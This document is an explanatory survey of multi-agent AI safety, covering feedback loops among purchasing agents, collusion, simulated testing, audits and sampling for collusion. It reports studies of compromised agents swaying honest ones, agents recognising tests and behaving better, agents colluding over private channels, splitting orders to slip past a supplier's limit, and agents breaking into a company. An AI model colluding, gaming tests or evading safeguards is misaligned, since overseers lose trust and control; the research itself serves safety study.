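# Ways to make populations of AI agents safe, and how they compare

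## Why safe agents can form an unsafe population

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sending messages, with little human direction. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which plans the steps and picks the tools. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A population is a set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not they share an owner, a model or a goal. Two agents that bid in the same auction form a population even if they never exchange messages, because each bid changes the price the other faces.

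Multi-agent safety is the study of how populations of AI agents behave and how to keep them from doing harm. It is a separate subject because developers mostly train and test their systems one at a time, and, as the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute (2025) wrote, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

How much anyone can do about this depends heavily on who owns the agents. When one owner runs the whole team, as with a software company's coding agents, that owner can read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch everything off. Such teams can still go wrong, as in an experiment described in Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned. Several agents shared a file system, and one of them invented a contact list. A second agent made an empty file whose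 name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that a real list had been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people kept telling them there was no list. One organisation had authority over every agent in that experiment, but when agents belong to many owners, no single organisation's controls reach all of them. Some owners may have agreed on common rules beforehand. In open environments, such as the public internet, they have not, and an agent may know very little about the other agents it deals with. Most current cases are still one-owner teams, but populations with many owners are beginning to appear, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals from June 2026.

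### A hundred purchasing agents

A group can fail even when every member behaves sensibly. Suppose a hundred firms each run an agent that buys the same component. Each firm needs 100 units a week, and each agent can see the average order of the other ninety-nine from the week before. If that average was the usual 100, the agent orders 100. If it was higher, a shortage may be coming, so the agent orders 100 plus 1.2 times the excess over 100, as a careful human buyer might well do.

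If a tester examines one agent on its own, in a steady market where the others order 110, the agent orders 112 every week, and the tester sees no cause for alarm.

Now all hundred agents operate together. One week, ten of the firms get a rush job and order 200 units each, once, which raises the average order to 110. The next week the average is 112, then 114.4, then about 117, because the agents are responding to each other's responses. After *t* weeks the average excess is 10 × 1.2^*t*. In the ninth week combined orders pass 15,000 units, though the firms need only 10,000. By the thirteenth, the average firm is ordering more than twice what it uses. If the supplier can make only 15,000 units a week, there is by now a real shortage, and in a sense every agent was right to expect one.

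With a multiplier of 0.8 instead of 1.2, the disturbance dies away, with values of 108, 106.4, about 105, and so on back to 100. In the single-agent test, the two versions differ by four units. In a market, a disturbance dies away if the average multiplier across the whole population is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. An agent with a multiplier of 1.2 therefore does no harm among cautious agents but a good deal among agents like itself, and a firm that knows only its own agent cannot tell which kind of population that agent is in.

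The toy model leaves out storage costs, prices and the manager who would surely notice a warehouse filling up. But loops like this do occur. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon adjusted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as amusing and fortunately harmless.

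A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part has it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, using a counterexample with three capabilities. One is forbidden and requires the other two together, and each of two agents has one of those two. The agents can reach the forbidden capability together, though neither can alone. An analysis that maps only which single capability leads to which other will miss this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that send each other numbers, by constructing pairs in which each agent is safe on every possible input but the two together are not. The paper also notes that the whole system can always be analysed as a single bigger agent, but this helps only someone who can see the whole system, and there may be no such person when the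 agents have many owners.

These proofs show that safe agents don't guarantee a safe population, but a two-agent counterexample can't establish how often real populations fail. The "and" in the proof does have everyday counterparts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the case of a well-behaved system that removes the last bottleneck in somebody's harmful project through permissible help, such as explaining an architecture, interpreting some logs or adapting existing code to a new setting. After a group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may also lack good properties that its members have, such as accepting correction or being easy to monitor.

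### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers, wrote the most widely used classification of these failures for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in this area. They sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. One of the report's own experiments paired a driving model that had learned the American practice of pulling right for an ambulance with one that had learned the Indian practice of pulling left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small and the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, but the mechanism does not depend on either, because each convention works when every driver follows it and can fail when the two are mixed.

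In conflict, the agents have different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. This definition covers overfished lakes as well as wars. In GovSim, a test in which language models share a resource such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54 per cent of the time. The purchasing agents are also an example of conflict, since every firm would have done better if all of them had kept ordering 100.

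Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible for the agents, or for the market they act in, do not want. When German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets overall. This is the strongest evidence of the three examples because it is the only one from real commerce, but the researchers inferred collusion from the margins, and the algorithms were far simpler than today's agents.

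Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make them worse. Making each agent faithful to its principal therefore does not solve them, since two faithful agents will fight if their principals want the same scarce thing.

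The report also names seven risk factors, the mechanisms through which any of these failures can come about:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not, and may have reason to hide it;
- network effects, where a small change in the members or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour traits that nobody set out to produce;
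- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops, as the purchasing agents did;
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make promises that others believe, or commit themselves to threats they should never have made;
- emergent agency, where the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security, where attackers use many agents at once, or an attack on one agent spreads to others.

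The list is not exhaustive, and its entries overlap. For example, a conflict may begin with private information and then escalate through a feedback loop.

### Where the question came from

People have worried about groups of machines for decades. Richard Ngo's blog post *AGIs as collectives* (2020) is an early statement of the problem in its present form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought it fairly likely that developers would train AGIs in groups. Even a developer who trained only one, he pointed out, would have good reason to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. He therefore compared a collective of AGIs with a single system able to do the same amount of intellectual work.

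He thought a collective might have an advantage in interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what goes on inside it. Its members must pass information in a common language, and narrowing the channel could make their messages easier to follow. A commenter objected that a narrow channel rewards compression, and well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decode them. A collective is also flexible because it can reorganise itself, much as people can change how they work together more easily than they can change their brains. Fine-tuning, or retraining towards new goals, looked harder for a collective because it is difficult to work out which member deserves credit for a joint result. One agent's clumsy first attempts at a new skill can also lower the others' performance, which teaches it to stop trying. A collective might have more or less agency, the degree to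 which a system pursues goals of its own. Members with different goals might pull against each other and leave the whole less driven, but competition among them might also make the whole more dangerous, as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

Ngo thought the choice would depend mostly on how developers trained the members, and that with training held equal it was unclear which kind to prefer. The commenter who had raised the point about compression also doubted that there is a real distinction between one AI and many, and a second commenter denied that a system is safer just because it has less agency. Those objections still have some force, but they matter less once the agents have different owners, because nobody can retrain such a collection as a unit, whether it counts as one AI or many.

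Five years later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea. The members of Ngo's collective are each generally intelligent, but this paper argues that general intelligence may appear first in a group whose members all fall short of it. It calls such a group a patchwork AGI. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone: one gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent hands out the work and writes the summary. The main reason to expect such groups is cost, since firms will not pay for the best general model where a cheap specialist will do. Common standards for communication between agents also make specialists easy to combine.

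One worry is that a network of agents could gain broad abilities that its members lack, without anyone noticing. There is no single system to evaluate, and there may be no clear moment when it happens. One proposal is to watch for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects.

This is still a hypothesis about future networks, as the paper makes clear, and some of its support is out of date. The paper cites the limits of single agents, most of which could then handle only software tasks of under three hours. METR, an organisation that measures this, reported at least 16 hours for one model in May 2026. The stronger single agents become, the less anyone needs a patchwork to get general ability. The argument from cost still holds because it requires only that single agents be expensive.

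By mid-2026, the large funders agreed that the field lacked basic science. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supported by Google.org. The announcement said that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor the sudden changes that can occur when many agents interact. The call covered test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, systems that establish identity and reputation, and oversight of populations already in use. Grants run for one or two years and are capped at $1 million each. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. On 13 August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) said that a rise in real-world interactions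 between agents was imminent, but that there was a lot of uncertainty about what they would look like at scale.

### Six routes and five questions

Proposals for making populations safe fall into six main groups. Simulated testing runs many agents together in an artificial setting to see how the group behaves before deployment. In an audit, outsiders, or at least a separate team, examine the agents, their records or their joint behaviour. Incident reporting collects accounts of harm that agents caused or nearly caused, so that other operators can learn from them. Network design determines which agents can send messages, data or instructions to which others. Rules and incentives penalise harmful conduct or reward good conduct, for instance in the controlled markets that Tomašev and colleagues favour. Selective reproduction means choosing which agents to copy, build on or retire, so that safe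 traits become common. It also raises the question of who may copy agents at all.

These methods differ too much for a ranking alone to be useful, but five questions apply to all of them. The purchasing agents example shows why each question matters.

Methods can be compared by the access they require. Anyone with access to the order book could have spotted the runaway market, but finding the multiplier that caused it requires access to the agents themselves, which a hundred firms may not want to give.

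Methods differ in when they act. Nine weeks passed between the rush job and the shortage. Agents that traded once a second would get through the same nine rounds in nine seconds, so a method that waits for a person to read a report would act too late to prevent the shortage.

If one of the hundred firms lowers its multiplier from 1.2 to 0.8, the average barely changes. At least 51 must do so to bring the average below 1, and each of them has to accept smaller orders while the others are still stocking up.

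Testing combinations of agents takes many more tests than testing each agent individually, and the gap widens as the population grows. Testing 100 agents individually takes 100 tests, while testing every pair takes 4,950 and testing every group of three takes 161,700. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, so any method that tests combinations needs a way to choose among them.

Agents may adapt to a safeguard. Suppose the supplier starts to query every order above 150 units. An agent whose task is to secure stock may find that two orders of 140 go through without a query. If the agents copy one another's methods, all hundred can then do the same.

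## Testing populations in simulation before deployment

A supplier could test how a hundred purchasing agents behave together by running them all in an artificial market before any of them places a real order. The runaway orders would have shown up there without anyone losing money. It is hard to know how far to trust such a test, because an artificial market never exactly matches the real one.

### The steps of a test

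The tester first chooses the agents and gives them goals. For the component market, the tester uses a hundred copies of the agent, each keeping one firm in stock. If the real market will contain agents from several makers, the test needs them too. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies that ran on language models for up to 15 days. The one that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept order and lost no members, while the one on Gemini 3 Flash logged 683 crimes. A society that mixed models had more disagreement than any of the others, which averaging the single-model results would not have predicted.

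The next step is to define the setting, including what each agent can see, what it can do, whether it can send messages, and how long the run lasts. Small omissions can change the result. For example, the purchasing agents affect one another only through the average order, so a test that hid that number from them would reveal no problem.

The tester then varies one thing, such as the multiplier, and holds everything else fixed. If the supplier's capacity also changed, either change could have caused a bad result.

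One run shows only one possible outcome, so the tester repeats each version with many seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. If a group does not fail in any of *n* independent runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 53 per cent after four runs without a failure, and it takes about 300 such runs to lower it to 1 per cent.

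The tester has to measure the group, for instance its total orders per week, since each purchasing agent looked fine by itself. The tester should also decide before the first run what result would block deployment, or they may be tempted to explain a bad one away. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) offers a template in which the tester rejects a set-up if the group collapses too often, if members sacrifice one another too often, or if behaviour drifts too far over repeated use. The deployer chooses the limits and has to test again after any change to the models, prompts or rules.

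### Simple rules and language models

In the older type of simulation, such as the purchasing market, each agent follows a short rule that a programmer wrote. These simulations need very little computing power. In a doctoral thesis, Suarez reports that Neural MMO, a game world for training agents by trial and error, handles 128 agents on a single processor core at 3,000 agent-steps a second, or more than ten million an hour. At that speed, a tester can try multipliers across the range from 0.5 to 1.5 and find that trouble starts at 1. But an agent of this type never does anything outside its rule, so it could not have invented a contact list or mistaken an empty file for a corrupted one.

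Agents that run on language models can do both, but they cost far more. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), 16 agents cost about $20,000 in fees over two weeks. That was a programming project rather than a safety test, but 300 runs of that size would cost $6 million.

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) measured how language-model agents respond to one another in harmless conditions, expressed that response as a simple rule, and used the rule to forecast what the same population would do under attack.

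### Forecasting an attack from harmless behaviour

In this experiment, twelve agents running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, act as security analysts. All of them see the same alert about a data transfer, and each either escalates it to a human or dismisses it. In every round, the program draws twelve random pairs. Neither partner sees the other's current choice, but each agent remembers its last five encounters. The agents are told that they gain 100 points for matching their partner and lose 50 for differing, so their instructions push them to conform. The experiment tests whether they settle on escalating or dismissing the alert.

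Every agent is honest for the first 15 rounds. The experimenters then replace some of them with committed agents, which dismiss the alert every time, whatever the evidence. The committed agents represent agents that an attacker has taken over or that rely on poisoned data.

Interaction changed the agents' decisions even before the attack. Two of the alerts were identical except that a minor log entry was missing from one and late in the other. An agent deciding alone dismissed them with probabilities of 39 and 34 per cent, and most of that small gap disappeared when the prompt listed the options in the other order. In a group of twelve honest agents, the probabilities were about 26 and 54 per cent. Testing the agents one at a time would have given no reason to expect such a large gap.

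To make the forecast, Magistrali and Shani took the honest agents' decisions from the harmless rounds and sorted them by *d*, the number of the last five partners that had dismissed the alert. The average probability of dismissal at each value of *d* gives a response curve, *g*(*d*). Now suppose that *k* of the *N* agents are committed and that the honest ones dismiss at rate *m*. A random partner then dismisses with probability

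φ = (*k* + (*N* − *k*)*m*) / *N*.

The chance that an agent remembers *d* dismissals is the chance of *d* heads in five tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability φ. Averaging *g*(*d*) over those chances gives the rate at which honest agents will dismiss next. The forecast is the value of *m* for which this next rate equals *m*, so the rate stays constant. With five committed agents among twelve, that value is 68 per cent. Partners then dismiss 81 per cent of the time, agents remember about four dismissals out of five on average, and honest agents with such memories dismiss 68 per cent of the time.

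Magistrali and Shani recorded three forecasts before they ran the attacks, and then ran each attack four times.

| Committed agents among 12 | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

This is a good result, but it is easier to get than it looks. Predicting 65 per cent every time would also have stayed within the five-point passing margin, though with an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the curve. In groups of 12, 24 and 48, the same curve's predictions were within 3.3 points but always slightly too high.

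The method did much worse on the alert with the missing log entry, even with a new curve measured for that alert. In the last three rounds, the forecast dismissal rate was 43 per cent for a short attack and the actual rate was 58 per cent. For a long attack, the forecast was 48 per cent and the actual rate was 60 per cent. One likely reason is that the curve was based on little data for the conditions the attack created. Honest agents rarely dismissed this alert, so the harmless rounds contained only 11 decisions by an agent that remembered five dismissals.

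The average rate also does little to predict when a group will be captured. Magistrali and Shani count a group as captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents dismiss the alert for three rounds running. With six committed agents, all eight groups were captured within 60 rounds, and seven within 20. But one of eight groups with no attackers was also captured, through ordinary fluctuation. An alarm triggered by growing fluctuations gave warning before only one capture in 18.

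Agents were much harder to sway when they had an explicit rule than when they relied on judgement. When the instructions forbade dismissing any alert with a missing audit record, six committed agents using persuasive arguments raised the dismissal rate only from about 1 to 5 per cent. The large effects occurred in borderline cases, which had no clearly right answer.

### When the remedies failed

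One possible remedy is to let the agents read one another's reasons. In groups of twelve with three committed agents, the attack raised average dismissals of the missing-entry alert from 26 to 47 per cent when reasons were hidden. When reasons were visible, dismissals fell from 43 to 41 per cent. Most of the apparent protection arose because visible reasons had already raised dismissals before the attack.

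A stricter trial used the other alert and six committed agents. The experimenters copied each group after its harmless rounds and continued it both with and without the attack. They also added a control in which agents saw random words in place of reasons. Each condition had six groups.

| What agents saw of honest reasons | Dismissals, no attack | Dismissals, attack | Groups captured under attack | Average round of capture (counted as 60 if none) |
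|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| The real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

Real reasons made the agents less responsive to the attackers, but they also left the groups so close to the threshold that five of the six crossed it with no attackers present. Gibberish delayed capture far longer, the opposite of what Magistrali and Shani had predicted. Making each decision depend half on an agent's private judgement also helped little. It prevented capture in two pilot runs but reduced the effect of the attack by only 1.6 points, short of the three the experimenters had required.

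Removing the attackers worked better. When new honest agents replaced them, average dismissals of this alert returned to about the old level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30. When nobody replaced them, all four groups recovered within nine rounds but relapsed between rounds 48 and 56. None of the four groups with replacements relapsed, but the experimenters followed those groups for only 55 rounds, and a repeat with eight groups was inconclusive.

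All of these population results come from one small model. The Qwen, Gemma and Phi models that Magistrali and Shani tried were nearly certain about almost every alert, so the method had no wavering to measure and could not produce a forecast. It works only on a population whose members disagree a little in normal operation, and it is unclear how many real populations do.

### Same agents, different rules

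Magistrali and Shani changed the members of a group. Chen kept the members the same and changed a single rule.

In Chen's game, three agents hold 12 units in total and have up to three rounds to contribute a required sum to a common fund. If the fund is short after a round, one of five rules decides who is eliminated. The rules eliminate the poorest agent, the richest, one at random, one chosen by vote, or nobody until the end. An eliminated agent takes its remaining units with it. If the fund is still short after the last round, every agent is eliminated. Elimination represents what an operator might do to an agent after a joint failure, such as slowing it down or shutting it off.

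Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents can contribute that amount between them. But if the poorest agent is eliminated when the fund falls short, the richer two can also contribute nothing in the first round and wait until the poorest is gone before contributing.

Chen combined every way of dividing 12 units among three agents with every target from 1 to 12, which gave 228 situations. Seven models played these under all five rules, for a total of 33,924 games. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Under the rule that the richest agent drops out, groups of Gemini 3 Pro lost 9 per cent of their members, their best result, and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 58 per cent, their worst. Under the rule of waiting until the end,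 groups of five of the models lost no members, but groups of Gemini 3 Pro lost 41 per cent. A platform that chose its rule after testing one model could therefore cause harm by admitting another.

Eliminating the poorest was the only consistently bad choice, since it was not the clear winner in any situation for any model. Chen then tested whether the payoffs or the wording caused the trouble, using GPT-5.1, the model most prone to it. Deleting the sentence that said the poorest would be eliminated left the payoffs unchanged, but the share of single-round games in which a poorest agent dropped out fell from 81 to 22 per cent. In three-round games the share was still 65 per cent, because the agents saw who dropped out and inferred the rule.

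This experiment is cleaner than most because only one thing differs between the versions, but it includes only three agents, which cannot talk to one another. Chen lists what would undermine a passing result: hidden communication, collusion, larger coalitions, changes to a model or a prompt, and any difference between the trial and the real deployment. Several of these are normal when the agents have many owners.

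### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In open-ended tests, by contrast, the designers build a world, give the agents a broad goal and watch what they do. In late October 2026, Y Combinator Labs and the start-up Olam Labs reported one in which they put 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation.

The colony had no appointed leader, but according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to an agent called Ada, whose name came first in the directory. Ada soon became the leader, assigning work and deciding where to build. Monsters killed 22 characters on the first night. The characters revived immediately and lost only their equipment, but Ada later told everyone to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks, and food began to run out. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft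 to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four agents then spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* describes a colony of AI agents in which Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent, and a third agent picked it up and ate it. The colony reviewed the incident and ruled that rations must go into chests labelled with a name. The word for throwing appeared in 7 messages before the incident and in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

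This was one run of one model, so it cannot show how often any of these things happen, but it does suggest hypotheses. For example, the order of names in a directory may be enough to create a hub, an agent with far more connections than most. Shuffling the directory over 20 runs would be a fair test. The colony also shows how easily a tester can measure the wrong thing, because a tester who counted only deaths would have judged the shelters a success.

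Bugs in the simulator can make results misleading. In a team game from the same series, a bug stopped characters from breaking blocks. The GPT-6.1 Sol agents found the cause and shared workarounds, while several Claude Opus 5.5 agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. Someone who saw only the score might mistake the bug's effects for a difference in strategy.

A simulated society can also be stable partly because its designers intervened. In *Project Sid* (2024), an earlier set of Minecraft societies, agents took up specialised roles and changed their own collective rules. But one of the designers told BBC Science Focus (*1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*) that the team had to add mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing.

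### How large and how realistic

Much larger experiments may be useful because game theory can handle interactions among agents only by leaving out most of the detail, and some effects may depend on that detail or appear only at scale. A large simulation could reveal such an effect, and theorists could then try to prove something about it in a simpler model. Armies have used war games for similar reasons for over a century. AI researchers have an advantage over armies because their simulations can run the actual program that a firm intends to deploy. They could test, for instance, whether more believable promises help agents that make mistakes, or which change to the agents does the most good if only a minority of them adopt it.

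Several practical obstacles limit these tests. Even a large budget covers only a tiny fraction of the possible starting points. People cannot read millions of messages, so other AI systems have to do much of the evaluation. Giving agents real internet access makes a simulation more realistic, but it also means they can do real damage.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid agent society needs four things: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population whose members keep affecting one another. Lee and colleagues believe nobody has built one yet, and the tests above are consistent with that. Chen's agents have their own objectives, but there are only three, and the 50 agents in the Minecraft colony shared a single goal. Lee and colleagues also warn that the more complex a simulated society becomes, the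 harder it is to find out what caused its behaviour. Their definition excludes agents that meet on the open internet without shared rules, so even a test that met it would not cover the populations that people control least.

A more basic objection is that a simulation contains only the co-players and rules that its designers imagined. The agents can still surprise people, as they did in the chicken affair, which nobody scripted, but only by using what the designers gave them. If the artificial component market does not allow split orders, no test in it will show an agent getting around the supplier's limit of 150 by placing two orders of 140. I think this is a decisive reason not to treat a clean result as proof of safety.

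 It has much less force against using simulations to find failures, since a single bad run is reason enough to look more closely.

Comparing a simulation with records of real populations would show how much it leaves out, but populations with many owners are too new to have produced many records, and each firm keeps its own logs. Magistrali and Shani checked their forecasts against further simulations, so the small errors they found do not yet show how accurate the method would be in a working security team. Rebuilding past incidents as tests would provide some of the missing comparisons between simulations and real events.

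### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simulations contain many clues, such as tidy scenarios and a world in which nothing happens outside the task. If agents behave better when they recognise a test, the results understate the danger. Suppose a population would cause harm in 10 per cent of real cases, but its agents recognise the simulation in 80 per cent of runs and then cause no harm. The tester would see harm in only 2 per cent of runs. Running the simulation with more random seeds would make that figure more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

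An agent that notices it is in a simulation can tell the others. If each of 50 agents had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing, at least one would notice in 92 per cent of runs (1 − 0.95^50). Copies of the same model would tend to notice in the same runs, which lowers that figure, but a larger group still gives more chances for one agent to notice and warn the others.

A simulation can also make agents look more ruthless than they would be in deployment, because they may take the scenario for a game. Chen's standard instructions told the agents to survive and become the richest. When the goal was cooperative instead, the poorest GPT-5.1 agent dropped out in 68 per cent of three-round games, down from 87 per cent. The competitive wording therefore explains some of the ruthlessness but not most of it. Neither Chen nor Magistrali and Shani checked whether the models knew they were in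 a test, so the size and even the direction of any bias in their results are unknown.

### Simulated testing and the five questions

A simulated test requires working agents, but not always access to their internals. Chen used the model providers' ordinary paid interfaces, while Magistrali and Shani also needed the probabilities behind each choice. Competing firms may refuse to lend out even a working agent, because a rival could learn its buying habits by trading against it. The marketplace where the agents trade could run the test for the firms if they trust it.

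The test is done before deployment, so it does not matter how fast the agents act in use. But its result goes out of date. Under Chen's template, every change of model, prompt or rule calls for a new test, and among a hundred firms, at least one will nearly always be making such a change.

One firm can test alone, using stand-ins for the other 99 firms' agents. It will discover the runaway market only if the stand-ins have multipliers similar to those of the real agents. Even then, at least 51 firms must lower their multipliers to prevent it.

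Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical. Testing each pair among 100 agents eight times takes 39,600 runs. Treating agents with the same model and instructions as one type helps, but even five types can make up a population of 100 in about 4.6 million ways. Forecasting from a measured response curve avoids most of these runs, as long as the curve still holds in the new population.

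Firms that know the test scenarios will adjust their agents until they pass. Testers can counter this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often, but secrecy does little against an agent that can tell any simulation from the real market and adapt its behavior to the test.

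## Auditing agents, their interactions and the whole group

Unlike someone running a simulation, an auditor can examine what agents did in the real market, including tricks that nobody thought to build into a test. But the auditor needs someone to have kept records and whoever holds them to hand them over.

### One agent, an exchange, a market

In the component market, an auditor could start by feeding a single agent a series of made-up order averages. This would reveal the agent's multiplier of 1.2, but not whether the other ninety-nine agents make that multiplier dangerous.

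The auditor could instead examine exchanges, meaning the messages, files, payments and instructions that pass between agents. In the component market, the auditor would find nothing this way, because the agents never write to each other. In the experiment with the invented contact list, tracing the empty file back to its maker would have shown where the mistake began, while examining one of the agents hunting for the list would have shown only that the agent was stubborn.

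Or the auditor could measure only the group as a whole, for instance its total orders, its prices, or how many of its members behave almost identically. Suppose 60 of the hundred agents always change their orders on the same day and by similar amounts. They probably run on the same model or have copied the same method, so one flaw could make all 60 fail. This kind of audit needs the least cooperation. For example, the economists who studied German petrol stations worked from margins. But an auditor can't tell from a margin which algorithm raised it, or whether anyone intended the result.

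| What the auditor examines | What the auditor needs | What it would reveal in the component market | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | The working agent or its instructions | A multiplier of 1.2 | How common that multiplier is |
| Exchanges | Message logs, with names that stay the same | Nothing, since there are no messages | Influence through prices or orders |
| The whole group | The order book | Excess orders growing by a fifth each week | Which agents are responsible |

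### Names, logs and someone to answer for each agent

These audits are much easier if the auditor can tell which agent did what, and on whose behalf. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes systems outside the agents that would make this possible. It uses the instance as its unit, meaning one running copy of an agent for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, so finding no problems in one does not show that the other is safe.

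Identity binding ties an agent instance, or its actions, to a legal person, much as a number plate ties a car to its registered driver. It requires verifying who the person is and then linking that identity to the agent. Certification lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about an instance, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its owner has authorised. An agent ID holds this information in a form that other parties can read. The ID is of little use until those parties recognise it, so the first firms to adopt one gain little.

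Without identity binding, one buyer could run 40 of the hundred purchasing agents under 40 names. An auditor who counted names would think the market was competitive when one customer dominated it. Chan and colleagues discuss the general form of this trick, the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to undermine a network.

An agent can be bound to a person without making that person's name public. A trusted intermediary could keep the names and release one only to an authorised party, for example in a lawsuit. The person also need not bear all the blame. An employee may run the agent while a manager reviews its work and an insurer covers part of the risk, so an auditor may need several names. Banks already check their customers' identities, but many online services know only a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between two agents.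 People can also remove a name attached to an agent's output by stripping out metadata and sometimes by removing watermarks.

An auditor can learn from an ID whose agent it is, but still needs a log of what the agent did. A useful log records what the agent received as well as what it sent, and is stored somewhere the agent cannot write to.

### How many agents to check

Auditors can rarely examine every agent. Suppose a population has 1,000 agents, 10 of which are corrupt, and the auditor examines 300 chosen at random. The chance of missing all ten is

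(700/1000) × (699/999) × … × (691/991),

which is just under 3 per cent. The audit therefore includes at least one corrupt agent about 97 per cent of the time. If each examination exposes a corrupt agent only half the time, the chance of catching one is still about 80 per cent.

Sampling works much less well when the fault lies in a relationship between agents. Suppose two agents are colluding, and this can be detected only by comparing them. The sample includes both with probability (300/1000) × (299/999), or about 9 per cent. For a ring of three, the probability of including all the members is below 3 per cent. To have a 50 per cent chance of including both members of the pair, the auditor would have to examine roughly 707 agents, and for a 95 per cent chance, about 975.

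Sampling messages instead of agents helps a lot in detecting collusion. If two colluding agents exchanged ten incriminating messages and the auditor reads a random 30 per cent of all messages, the chance of reading at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. This assumes that the log covers every channel the two agents used and that the auditor can recognise an incriminating message without the rest of the conversation. The method cannot detect agents that collude only by watching each other's prices, because they leave no messages to sample.

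### Measuring collusion

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking agents' messages for collusion leads to the same conclusion as checking their actions. Groups of language-model agents worked together to assign software tickets, transfer hospital patients and schedule meetings. In each task, every agent controls some of the choices, and one formula scores the combined result. This structure, a distributed constraint optimisation problem, lets the experimenters compute what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently, without rerunning the whole conversation.

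Let *F* be the score that the group is supposed to maximise. A coalition is Δ-collusive if

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*) ≥ Δ,

where *x*\* is the set of choices that the group makes in normal operation and *x* is the set that results when the coalition deviates and everyone else keeps to a baseline. The definition concerns effects, so two merely incompetent agents could also satisfy it. And a coalition that takes a larger share of an unchanged total would escape it.

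To catch the second case, Nakamura and colleagues measure who gains by comparing the regret of coalition members with that of outsiders. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had by changing only its own choices, minus the reward it got. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. For example, if two members with a private channel have regrets of 0 and 1, and three outsiders have regrets of 2, 3 and 4, the averages are 0.5 and 3, so the coalition's advantage is 2.5. If the same pair has an advantage of 0.5 when everyone talks on one public channel, the private channel has added 2. Separately, another language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

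In the main experiment, two agents in each group got a private channel but no instruction to favour each other. In a second version, the pair were instructed to maximise their own joint reward. The experimenters did this with 19 models.

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
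| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

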